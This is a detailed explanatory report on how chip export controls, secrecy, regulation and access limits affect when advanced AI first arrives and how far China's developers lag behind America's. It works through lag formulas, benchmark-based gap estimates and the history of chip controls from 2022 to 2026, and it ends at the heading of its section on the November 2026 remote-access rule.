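# How secrecy, regulation and export controls affect when advanced AI arrives and who builds it first

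## What is being forecast, and how restrictions can change it

Governments and companies restrict AI development by withholding chips, keeping methods secret, limiting who may use a model, or regulating and pausing training. The best-known restrictions are American export controls, which require a licence to send goods, technology or services to a foreign destination or person. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how these controls moved from advanced chips bound for China in October 2022 to two finished AI models in June 2026.

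Most arguments for such measures are about time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the chip controls aim to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to advance its own. People who favour a pause in training want extra months for safety research. To check either claim, a forecaster has to estimate when a given capability will first exist anywhere, and also the order in which frontier developers will reach it and how far apart. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. A follower's capability lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it.

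### The first date and the order

A policy can change when advanced AI arrives without changing who builds it first, or the reverse. Suppose three developers, Alder and Birch in country A and Cedar in country B, are each trying to build a model with a capability specific enough to check, such as completing month-long software projects unaided.

| Policy | Alder (A) | Birch (A) | Cedar (B) | First date anywhere | A's lead over B |
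|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Jan 2028 | Mar 2028 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2028 | 9 months |
| A denies chips to B | Jan 2028 | Mar 2028 | Apr 2029 | Jan 2028 | 15 months |
| A makes its own developers wait 6 months | Jul 2028 | Sep 2028 | Oct 2028 | Jul 2028 | 3 months |
| A makes its own developers wait 12 months | Jan 2029 | Mar 2029 | Oct 2028 | Oct 2028 | B leads by 3 months |
| 12-month wait and chip denial together | Jan 2029 | Mar 2029 | Apr 2029 | Jan 2029 | 3 months |

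Denying chips to Cedar widens A's lead by six months but doesn't change the first date. The six-month wait delays the first date and shrinks the lead. The twelve-month wait delays A's developers by a year but the first date by only nine months, because Cedar reaches the capability in October. The first date is the earliest of all the developers' dates, so a delay that applies to one country's developers postpones the capability by the length of the delay or by that country's lead over the next unrestricted developer, whichever is shorter.

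The last row shows why someone who wants a pause may also want chip controls, because the controls lengthen the lead that the pause uses up. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that export controls and better security for models would serve both a national race and a global halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international moratorium.

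The table omits two things that matter later. The first is uncertainty about the dates. If Cedar had a one-in-ten chance of beating Alder, slowing Cedar would remove some of the scenarios in which the capability comes early, so the expected first date would be slightly later even if Alder's schedule did not change. The second is dependence between the dates. If a follower learns from the leader's publications or products, a delay to the leader will also delay the follower somewhat.

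### The inputs, and what each restriction takes away

Developers make progress using compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with models. Algorithms are the methods of training, and algorithmic progress means improvements that lower the compute needed for a given capability. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), the scholar Ben Buchanan named data, algorithms and compute the "AI Triad" and argued that compute gave the United States an unusually durable advantage because advanced semiconductors are concentrated and exportable. Another reason for the focus on compute, according to the paper, is that agencies already know how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure.

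A developer short of one input can partly make up for it with another. Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with half as many chips as its rival but methods twice as efficient has the same effective compute. Compute and data substitute for each other less well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the initial training of a language model has a best ratio of compute to data, and that adding more of one to make up for the other brings moderate gains which then diminish. Money pays for all of these inputs. Barnett and Scher list things to find out about Chinese developers, including their capital, chips, teams and datasets, their reliance on Western research and infrastructure, and whether regulation hinders them.

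Chip export controls restrict access to compute. They can cover the use of chips as well as ownership. On 15 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre elsewhere and using them over a network.

Developers use secrecy to protect algorithms, which are much harder to track across borders than chips. An algorithmic secret is a method or finding that improves training and that only its discoverer knows. Barnett and Scher argue that the American lead rests on these secrets, compute and model weights (a model's trained parameters), and in May 2025 they judged that developers guarded the secrets poorly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that breakthroughs rarely stay inside one institution or nation because researchers change employers and countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a similar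 problem with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge abroad anyway, they write, and Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

Limits on model access can affect the inputs to AI development, even though customers never had the model's weights or the chips behind it. They affect the supply of training data by restricting distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. How much this matters in practice is disputed. Just Security reports that US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the timeline made any real contribution from Fable 5 unlikely. Access limits can also affect another input, skilled people, if a rival developer's engineers use the model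 in their work.

Safety regulation mostly takes up developers' time and staff. The European Union's AI Act, as Caputo describes it, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A rule like this does not take away chips or methods, and its effect on timing depends on the stage of development at which it applies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asked for a voluntary framework under which, Compliance Week reports, developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days. If those days fall between the end of training and the launch, customers get the model later, but the date when the capability first exists does not change.

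A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute used in a training run or held by one actor, regardless of how much the developer could afford. Caps directly restrict the largest models, but they probably have less effect on algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow that progress dramatically.

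### Building a model and having access to one

The clearest case of restricting access to AI models without restricting their development came in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first American use of export controls on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that complying meant disabling both models for every customer. A second letter on 26 June exempted those employees and some trusted partners for Mythos. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce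 Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the end of the directive to 30 June, eighteen days after it began.

The order changed who could use the two models. It did not change when their capabilities first existed, because both models existed before the letter arrived, and it did not stop anyone abroad from building such a model. The order may also affect later models, because it kept some of Anthropic's own staff away from the company's best tools for two weeks, but that effect would be small and indirect compared with the immediate effect on customers.

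The phrase "who has it" is therefore ambiguous. A country may be years from building a frontier model and still use one the day it comes out. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle powers can control inference (the running of a trained model), deployment and data, but can't train models at the leaders' pace. Some forms of access are also more secure than others. A customer of a commercial service can lose access overnight, as happened in June. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, can use it for as long as they have the hardware. A spy service that steals the weights of a closed model is in much the same position. Any of these users may still be unable to build the next model.

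When advanced AI first arrives, and in what order developers reach it, depends on their ability to build it. Access to a model matters to that forecast only where it helps someone build, through distillation or as a research tool. Access may be all that matters for other questions, such as who can mount or repel a cyberattack.

### Four effects

*Slowing the target* is the effect supporters of a restriction usually intend. Even Chatham House, which thinks chip controls alone will largely fail, accepts evidence that they limit Chinese companies' compute. If the target is already behind the leader, a successful restriction puts it further behind but leaves the date advanced AI first arrives roughly unchanged.

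*Slowing everyone* happens when a restriction also burdens the side that imposes it. The June directive was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Chip controls cost the seller revenue that might have paid for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts Nvidia's lost sales at $8 billion in a quarter, but it also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence of harm to innovation at the affected firms, so lost sales do not necessarily slow progress. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that applying the June standard across the industry would essentially halt new model deployments. Even then, a developer could in principle keep training models that it was not allowed to sell.

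*Diverting effort to substitutes* weakens the restriction, sometimes at once and sometimes years later. Companies can change supplier quickly. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them abroad, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top chip importers. Building an alternative takes longer. When the United States kept the power to deny the GPS satellite signal, Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to produce similar duplication, even among allies. Trump made this argument about chips in November 2026, as quoted in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Barnett and Scher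 add that scarcity may push Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods. Customers can switch as well. An opinion piece from CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the June cut-off sent European and Asian buyers looking for less erratic suppliers when Chinese open-weight models offered them a cheaper choice.

*Provoking a response* differs from substitution in that the rival acts on someone else's inputs or changes how hard it races. Two days after the remote-access rule was announced, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China already had ways to retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* points to rare earths and to a suspended Chinese ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, with the suspension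 due to lapse in late November. Barnett and Scher worry that an openly declared American national project would draw China into an arms race or sabotage. Responses can also be cooperative. In the same week as the dispute over chip rentals, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, so a forecaster can put very little weight on the statement yet, but guardrails that bound both countries could delay the arrival of advanced AI without much changing the order in which countries build it.

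### Compared with what?

Each of these effects is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody can observe. Much of the public argument leaves out this comparison. Chatham House cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong and cheap model despite the controls, as evidence that Chinese laboratories adapt around hardware limits. The release shows that the controls did not stop DeepSeek, but not whether they slowed it, because we don't know what model DeepSeek would have trained, or when, if it had had all the chips it wanted. That model might have come months sooner, or hardly any sooner.

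The opposite mistake is to attribute everything that followed the controls to them. Chinese laboratories do concentrate on efficiency, and China is trying to build nearly all of its chip supply chain at home. But Brookings attributes the interest in efficiency and practical uses to several causes, including scarce compute, scarce capital and Beijing's own priorities. Some of this would have happened without American controls. Trump's remark about chips doesn't account for this either. If China would have built its own chip industry anyway, the controls explain only how much sooner it came or how much larger it grew because of them.

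A restriction should be compared with what would realistically happen without it, which is rarely a free market. Without the remote-access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies would probably go on renting chips in Southeast Asia while still unable to buy the best ones. The Bureau maintains that its 2023 rule had already prohibited such rentals, so the new rule changes practice more than it changes the law as the Bureau reads it. For the June directive, the comparison has to include the other models on sale. Anthropic maintained that the hacking skill that alarmed the government was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic is right, foreign users lost a product in June but very little of that capability.

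A forecaster starts with the current lag between developers, then estimates how much of each input a restriction removes after accounting for leakage and substitutes, and how rivals will respond. The forecaster needs all three to predict when advanced AI will first arrive and in what order developers will build it, and then compares both predictions with what would be expected without the restriction.

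## Measuring the lead and predicting it from computing power

### Looking back and looking forward

A follower's lag behind the leader can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. The forward-looking lag is the time from when the leader reached its current best score to when the follower matches it. Published gaps are usually backward-looking, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), because a forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

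The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ widely. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By scaling01's preliminary calculation, it scored about 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. OpenAI's models had passed that level four to five months earlier, so the backward-looking lag was about five months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, scored about 161. The trend in Chinese scores doesn't reach that level until roughly March 2027, so the forward-looking lag was about eleven months. The backward-looking lag would have been the same without Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3 scored well below it. Forecasters want the forward-looking lag, but almost all of the data is about the backward-looking one.

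Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces the index by fitting a statistical model in which each test has a difficulty and each AI model has a single underlying ability. This allows the index to rank AI models even when their scores come from different sets of tests. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that forecasters can use to convert points into months.

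Converting points to months is rough because progress comes in steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with a score of 144.6, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached on 31 March, a lag of eight months. Ten days after DeepSeek's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152.0. At 14 points a year, the 7.4-point gap equals a little over six months. Both estimates are valid, but Epoch's confidence interval for DeepSeek's score is about six points wide, or five months of progress at the frontier, so a difference of a month or two between estimates for a single model means very little.

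### The gap in 2026

Epoch's index provides the longest record of the gap between the two countries. NDTV reported more recent figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported others from a Mozilla study. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range from researchers in October 2026, and Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives several for late November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a rival to Epoch's index.

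| Date | Comparison | Backward-looking lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, Epoch's index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, Epoch's index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, UK institute's cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) | NDTV |
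| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and American frontier models, Mozilla | 4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | Chinese and American models, researchers' range | 3 to 6 months | Hindustan Times |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, Epoch's index | 6 to 7 months | Ahmed |
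| November 2026 | Chinese and American models, upper estimate | up to 9 months | Ahmed |

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also put the American lead at six to nine months. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI, quotes his remark as a typical argument against slowing down.

Several well-known figures belong in a different table because they measure the gap in score rather than time. TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found Chinese models 6% behind on leading tests in June 2026, down from 9% in May. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores behind the 2.7% figure as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where people vote between two models'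 answers.

Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, so the percentage is meaningless, but the 39-point difference implies that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model from the same company, at the same rate. Ordinary users' votes evidently don't separate models very well, so a near-tie on Arena is compatible with a lag of many months on harder tasks.

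### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lead depends most on the choice of tests. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on one index and about five months behind on the other. Agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. Epoch's tests include difficult mathematics, where it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was even more selective. As scaling01 points out, 24 of them tested vision or agentic work and none tested biology, chemistry, cyber skills or very long documents.

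Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the launch, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger systems on the way. In scaling01's extrapolation of the July trends on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. Ahmed reports that by late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method, the leading scores were 65 for the United States and 47 for China. The gap widened partly because of new American models and partly because of the new tests, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed. A trend that depends on one impressive release is a weak basis for a forecast.

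Developers can also tune their models to the tests. Epoch suggests that models trained on another model's outputs may be especially likely to do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Its example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do badly at recalling knowledge. American developers tune to benchmarks too, so tuning hides some of the lag only if followers do more of it. They probably do, at least on public tests that a small team can practise against, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

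Chinese models and open-weight models also differ, though the press often treats them as the same thing. They overlap heavily, but Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lag for Chinese models goes back to 2023, while its four-month estimate for open-weight models covers only the period since January 2026. The four-month estimate also depends on the method used. Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points over the same period, which equals nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Counting back to when the frontier last had a given score produces a short lag if the frontier has recently jumped.

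All of these figures use public release dates, but section 1's forecast is about when a capability first exists. The lag between the dates on which two developers have finished models is

> true lag = public lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch and about three and a half months before the general public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, in June. Chinese developers appear to release models more quickly. To account for this, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a newsletter article from December 2026, adds two months, its author's personal estimate, to Epoch's average gap of seven months. The correction could grow if American companies start to hold models back longer, because the public gap would shrink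 while the true gap stayed the same.

A national lag compares only the best developer in each country, so it doesn't show how the other developers rank. Google was already behind the leading Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Measured against the trend in Epoch's index, xAI's best public model has at times been one month behind the frontier and at times almost a year. An American developer outside the top two may therefore be closer to Moonshot or Z.ai than to Anthropic. A restriction that shifts China's lag by three months could change how Chinese companies rank against some American companies but not others.

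For the calculations below, seven months is a reasonable starting value for the public lag at the end of 2026, with a plausible range of four to nine. About nine months is a reasonable guess for the true lag, but a much weaker one, because it depends on what companies do in private.

### Deriving the lag from computing power

None of these measurements can show what the lag would be if the follower had fewer chips. Estimating that requires a model of what causes the lag. Epoch concludes that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and Anthropic, which favours export controls, calls it the most important ingredient. The simplest model therefore starts with compute and assumes everything else is equal.

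Suppose the follower has the same methods as the leader but R times less compute, and that the effective compute of both grows g-fold each year. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. If that was L years ago, the leader has since grown by a factor of g^L, so g^L = R. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

> lag in years = ln R / ln g

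If compute grows fivefold a year, roughly the recent pace for the largest training runs, and algorithmic progress triples efficiency each year, then g = 5 × 3 = 15. With R = 16, the lag is 2.77 / 2.71 = 1.02 years, or about 12 months. With R = 4, it is about 6 months.

The lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio R, so halving the follower's compute always adds the same amount, about three months at this growth rate, whether the follower started with half of the leader's chips or a sixteenth. A restriction can therefore remove a very large share of a country's chips and still change its lag by less than a year. For the same reason, an estimate of R that is wrong by a factor of two changes the predicted lag by only about three months.

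The formula could also explain why the gap has been roughly stable, since the lag is constant if R and g are. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much over time because the gap in their overall compute hasn't either. It concedes that the evidence is confusing, because the best models aren't always the ones with the most training compute and data on companies' total compute is scarce.

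The assumption that both sides share methods has some support. Chinese developers have produced important efficiency gains, but Epoch sees no reason to expect developers with little compute to find new methods faster than those with more. Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments, and a company with more compute can run more of them. The leader and the follower also learn from each other, particularly when the follower publishes its models. If both sides gain equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in effective compute stays tenfold.

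### Thirteen months predicted, six and a half observed

The best-known prediction of the American lead based on computing power is 13 months. ChinaTalk credits it to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which assumed that the leading American laboratories had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones and applied the historical relation between compute and capability. The observed lead is about six and a half months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

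The figure now appears in many places, but the sources are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours and Heffernan both repeat the 16, the 13 and the six and a half, and Heffernan adds that IFP worked from Epoch's index. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan is at the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which is affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. Together, these sources amount to roughly one estimate. ChinaTalk says that others have landed in a similar range, though with high variance.

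The formula's 12 months also provides little independent support. Solving the formula for g with 13 months and R = 16 gives growth of about 13-fold a year, close to the 15 assumed above, so the two calculations agree mostly because they start from similar inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, instead equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies that effective compute grows only three- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a 16-fold advantage would mean a lead of 14 to 29 months.

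The arithmetic does explain why the 80,000 Hours piece compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Halving the lag has the same effect as reducing the compute ratio to its square root, in this case from 16 to 4, which is also what four times as many chips would do.

Distillation may not account for the whole difference, for at least two reasons. First, the 13 months predicted from compute is the gap between when each side can build a model, while the observed six and a half months is the gap between when each side releases one. If the true lag is nearer nine months, only about four months need explaining. Second, the compute ratio is uncertain, and sources define it differently. ChinaTalk describes the 16 as the ratio between top laboratories, including chips that the Chinese ones rent abroad, while 80,000 Hours describes it as the ratio between the two countries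 and Heffernan as an advantage in training compute.

The predicted lag depends on which compute ratio is used. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5. With that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of a little over seven months, which matches Epoch's average and leaves no difference to attribute to distillation. Epoch's spending data suggest a longer lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together, and a ratio of 10 gives a lag of about ten months.

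The compute ratio between leading developers, 16, is more useful for predicting the lag than the ratio between national totals, 5, because a country's total includes many chips that no frontier developer uses. But the richest Chinese developers include Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far larger than MiniMax or Z.ai, and developers' compute is harder to observe than national totals. A range of 8 to 16 seems defensible, and it corresponds to a predicted lag of nine to twelve months.

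The observed lag also reflects any help the follower gets from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capabilities into those it would have on its own and those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They argue that the gap that matters for a slowdown is the one that would exist if the leader slowed down. The compute-only prediction is one attempt to estimate what a follower could do alone, although it still assumes that the follower knows the leader's methods.

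### Adding a delay for secret methods

That last assumption is easy to relax. Suppose the follower learns each of the leader's methods s years late, and that algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by a every year. The follower then trains with methods a^s times less efficient than the leader's, on top of having R times less compute. Its effective compute is lower by a factor of R × a^s, and the lag becomes

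> lag in years = (ln R + s ln a) / ln g

With a = 3 and g = 15, six months of complete secrecy adds 0.5 × 1.10 / 2.71 = 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months, to the lag. For R = 16, the lag rises from 12.3 months to 14.7. Each month of secrecy adds only 0.4 months because secrecy holds back the follower's methods but not the growth of its compute.

Complete secrecy means that the follower neither learns of nor independently discovers any of the leader's progress from the last six months. In practice secrecy is partial, and if a follower has half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the addition to the lead falls to about 1.2 months.

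But s is unlikely to be zero even when the leader publishes everything. Epoch points out that even if a company understood a rival's innovation on the day of release, it would still need a new training run, which might take three months. If the follower can't use the innovation until that run finishes, the formula adds 1.2 months.

### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

The threefold figure for algorithmic progress comes from models trained between 2012 and 2023 and covers only initial training, not later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Other published estimates are higher, at about sixfold a year. An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found that the compute needed to match a score that models had already reached on the Artificial Analysis index fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. This catch-up rate is a slightly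 different measure from the other estimates.

The table keeps compute growth at fivefold a year and changes only the algorithmic rate.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Lag if R = 16 | Lag if R = 4 | Added by six months of complete secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 12.3 months | 6.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 6x | 30x | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.2 months |
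| 16x (catch-up) | 80x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | – |
| 60x (catch-up) | 300x | 5.8 months | 2.9 months | – |

When algorithms improve faster, a chip advantage adds fewer months to the follower's lag and secrecy adds more. If they improve threefold a year, quartering the follower's compute adds about six months and a given level of secrecy adds 2.4. If they improve sixfold a year, the same compute cut adds under five months and the same secrecy adds 3.2. Anyone who thinks algorithms now improve much faster than threefold a year should therefore expect less from chip controls and more from secrecy than the central case suggests.

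The catch-up rate is arguably the right one for predicting an observed lag, because a follower is trying to match something that already exists. This rate already includes the effects of distillation, copied methods and knowing that a thing is possible. With R = 16, it gives a lag of six to eight months, which is about what people observe, without a separate allowance for distillation. The secrecy column is blank in the two catch-up rows because better secrecy would lower the catch-up rate itself, so adding a further delay would count the effect twice.

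This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The catch-up estimates for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold a year to almost 30,000-fold, a sign that the method is very sensitive to which models are in the data. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, which would make catching up look easier than it is. The same analysis estimated 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Over that interval, the predicted lag ranges from about 14 months to about 5 months, which is wide enough to fit nearly every existing estimate.

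### Where the model breaks

This simple model describes a steady state in which both sides grow at the same rate, and the main effect of chip controls is to make those rates differ. Denying the follower new chips doesn't remove its old ones, so its compute grows more slowly and R rises over time. Suppose R is 16 today, the leader's compute continues to grow fivefold a year and the follower's growth drops to threefold. The backward-looking lag is still 12 months on the first day, but a year later R is about 27 and the lag is 14.5 months. The forward-looking lag rises immediately to about 15 months, because the follower's effective compute now grows only ninefold a year and takes that long to grow 16-fold.

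There are reasons to expect something like this in the near term. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while Chinese developers face export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry. In April 2026 Epoch thought it unlikely that the gap would narrow much over the following two to three years, and quoted Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, as saying the gap may be widening. Epoch was much less sure about later years, because smuggling, rented chips and Chinese chip production could all reduce R again.

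Serving customers also complicates the prediction, because R should be the ratio of compute used to build the next model, and leaders have more customers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. If, to take invented shares, the leader uses half of its chips to serve users and the follower a quarter, a 16-fold advantage in total compute is only about an 11-fold advantage in research and training, and the predicted lag falls from 12.3 months to 10.5. Companies rarely publish the real shares and can change them quickly. A leader that felt threatened could move chips from customers to research without buying any more.

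The most serious difficulty in predicting the lead from computing power is AI that speeds up AI research. The company with the best models and the most chips to run them gets the largest speed-up, so its methods improve faster than its rivals'. In April 2026 Epoch described these gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and noted that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

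A backward-looking lag would register this very slowly. Suppose the leader's algorithmic progress doubles from threefold to sixfold a year and it keeps the new methods to itself, while the follower continues as before with R = 16. For the next twelve months the follower passes through levels the leader reached before the acceleration, and at the same speed, so the backward-looking lag stays at 12.3 months. By the end of that year the forward-looking lag is over 15 months and rising. If the leader also holds back its best models, outsiders will see no change in the published gap, and a forecaster would have to look for the acceleration in evidence about how much research the AI systems are doing.

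## How much computing power export controls withhold

Chip controls change R, the leader's compute divided by the follower's. To estimate the change, a forecaster has to compare the compute Chinese developers have now with what they would have had under open trade. Outsiders can estimate the current amount to within a factor of about two. The amount under open trade is much harder to estimate, partly because the US government has changed the rules almost every year and partly because the Chinese government has started blocking chip imports too.

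### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security first required licences for advanced AI chips going to China. The rule also covered chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which amended it a year later. The 2022 limits applied to a chip's arithmetic speed and to the bandwidth of its connections with other chips, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Nvidia cut the bandwidth and for a year legally sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100.

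BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with much stricter limits on arithmetic. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, a chip from the same period. It still had plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Analysts add up stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. An H20 counts as 0.15, although according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 at serving users.

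In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the change as an attempt to prevent loopholes. The change limits China's ability to make AI chips more than its ability to buy them.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious of the rules but had the least effect. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into tiers, national chip quotas, and a control on the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never limited chip exports.

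### Chips that Washington approved and Beijing turned away

In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to stop sales of the H20 as well. In July it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. China's internet regulator then banned Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200, with a 25% cut for the government.

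Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny applications to export chips like the H200 to China. It then began judging them case by case, subject to conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). For example, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Beijing was already discouraging purchases. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) relays a report that Chinese officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

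Records that a House committee published in November 2026 show that the United States approved far fewer AI chips for sale to China than companies requested, and that few of those had been delivered. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that companies asked to sell China 3.4 million H200s and equivalent AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. The department approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent wanted. It approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Nvidia had delivered none by May, and a Commerce official told the committee in July that very few chips had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

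Deliveries then picked up a little. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them without explaining why. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. But at $25,000 a chip, roughly the price of an H100 in two known smuggling cases, $2.4 billion buys only about 100,000 chips. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales or one of the figures is wrong.

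An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the approved chips alone would have added nearly a third to the stock that ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026. Beijing kept most of them out, so forecasters shouldn't count those as withheld by American controls. Nvidia's halt in November probably changed little, because Beijing was refusing the chips anyway. The Hong Kong stockpile, if it is as large as reported, is a reserve that Beijing could release.

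### The remote-access rule of November 2026

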